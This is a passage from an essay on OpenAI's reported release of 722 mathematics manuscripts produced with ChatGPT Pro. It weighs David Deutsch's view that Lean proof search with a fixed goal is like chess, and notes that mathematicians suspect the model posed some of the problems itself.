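Outsiders can't tell how much each contributed to the 722 manuscripts. OpenAI gave the average amount of computing per result, about three hours of thinking by its ChatGPT Pro service, and summarised the model's reasoning in ten cases, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. It didn't publish the prompts. More than half of the main results had no Lean proof, so Lean can't have been used for all the checking.

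Deutsch has another reason not to be impressed, which is that proving a given statement in Lean is closer to chess than to his idea of thinking. The task has a fixed goal and a program that recognises success. In his 2019 essay, he points out that chess programs have improved by confining their search ever more narrowly to moves that serve a fixed goal, whereas a person can decide to play for an interesting position instead of a win, or invent a different game. He thinks the search for understanding has no predetermined objective, because people create and revise their objectives as they go, and he agrees with Popper that there is no criterion of truth.

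Having a fixed goal does differ from most of science, but it doesn't follow that finding a proof creates no knowledge. Moshkovitz also had a fixed goal. If she had proved the Unique Games Conjecture, nobody would have dismissed her proof as an application of existing knowledge just because Subhash Khot had already stated the conjecture.

Deutsch's argument works better for the choice of problems. People stated the famous conjectures and decided that they were worth proving, but it is uncertain whether they did so for some of the less famous results. Several mathematicians suspect that the model posed these problems itself. They told Scientific American that they doubted anyone at OpenAI would have thought of the questions, some of which were very specific or went against what experts believed. OpenAI didn't respond when the magazine asked, according to Infobae.
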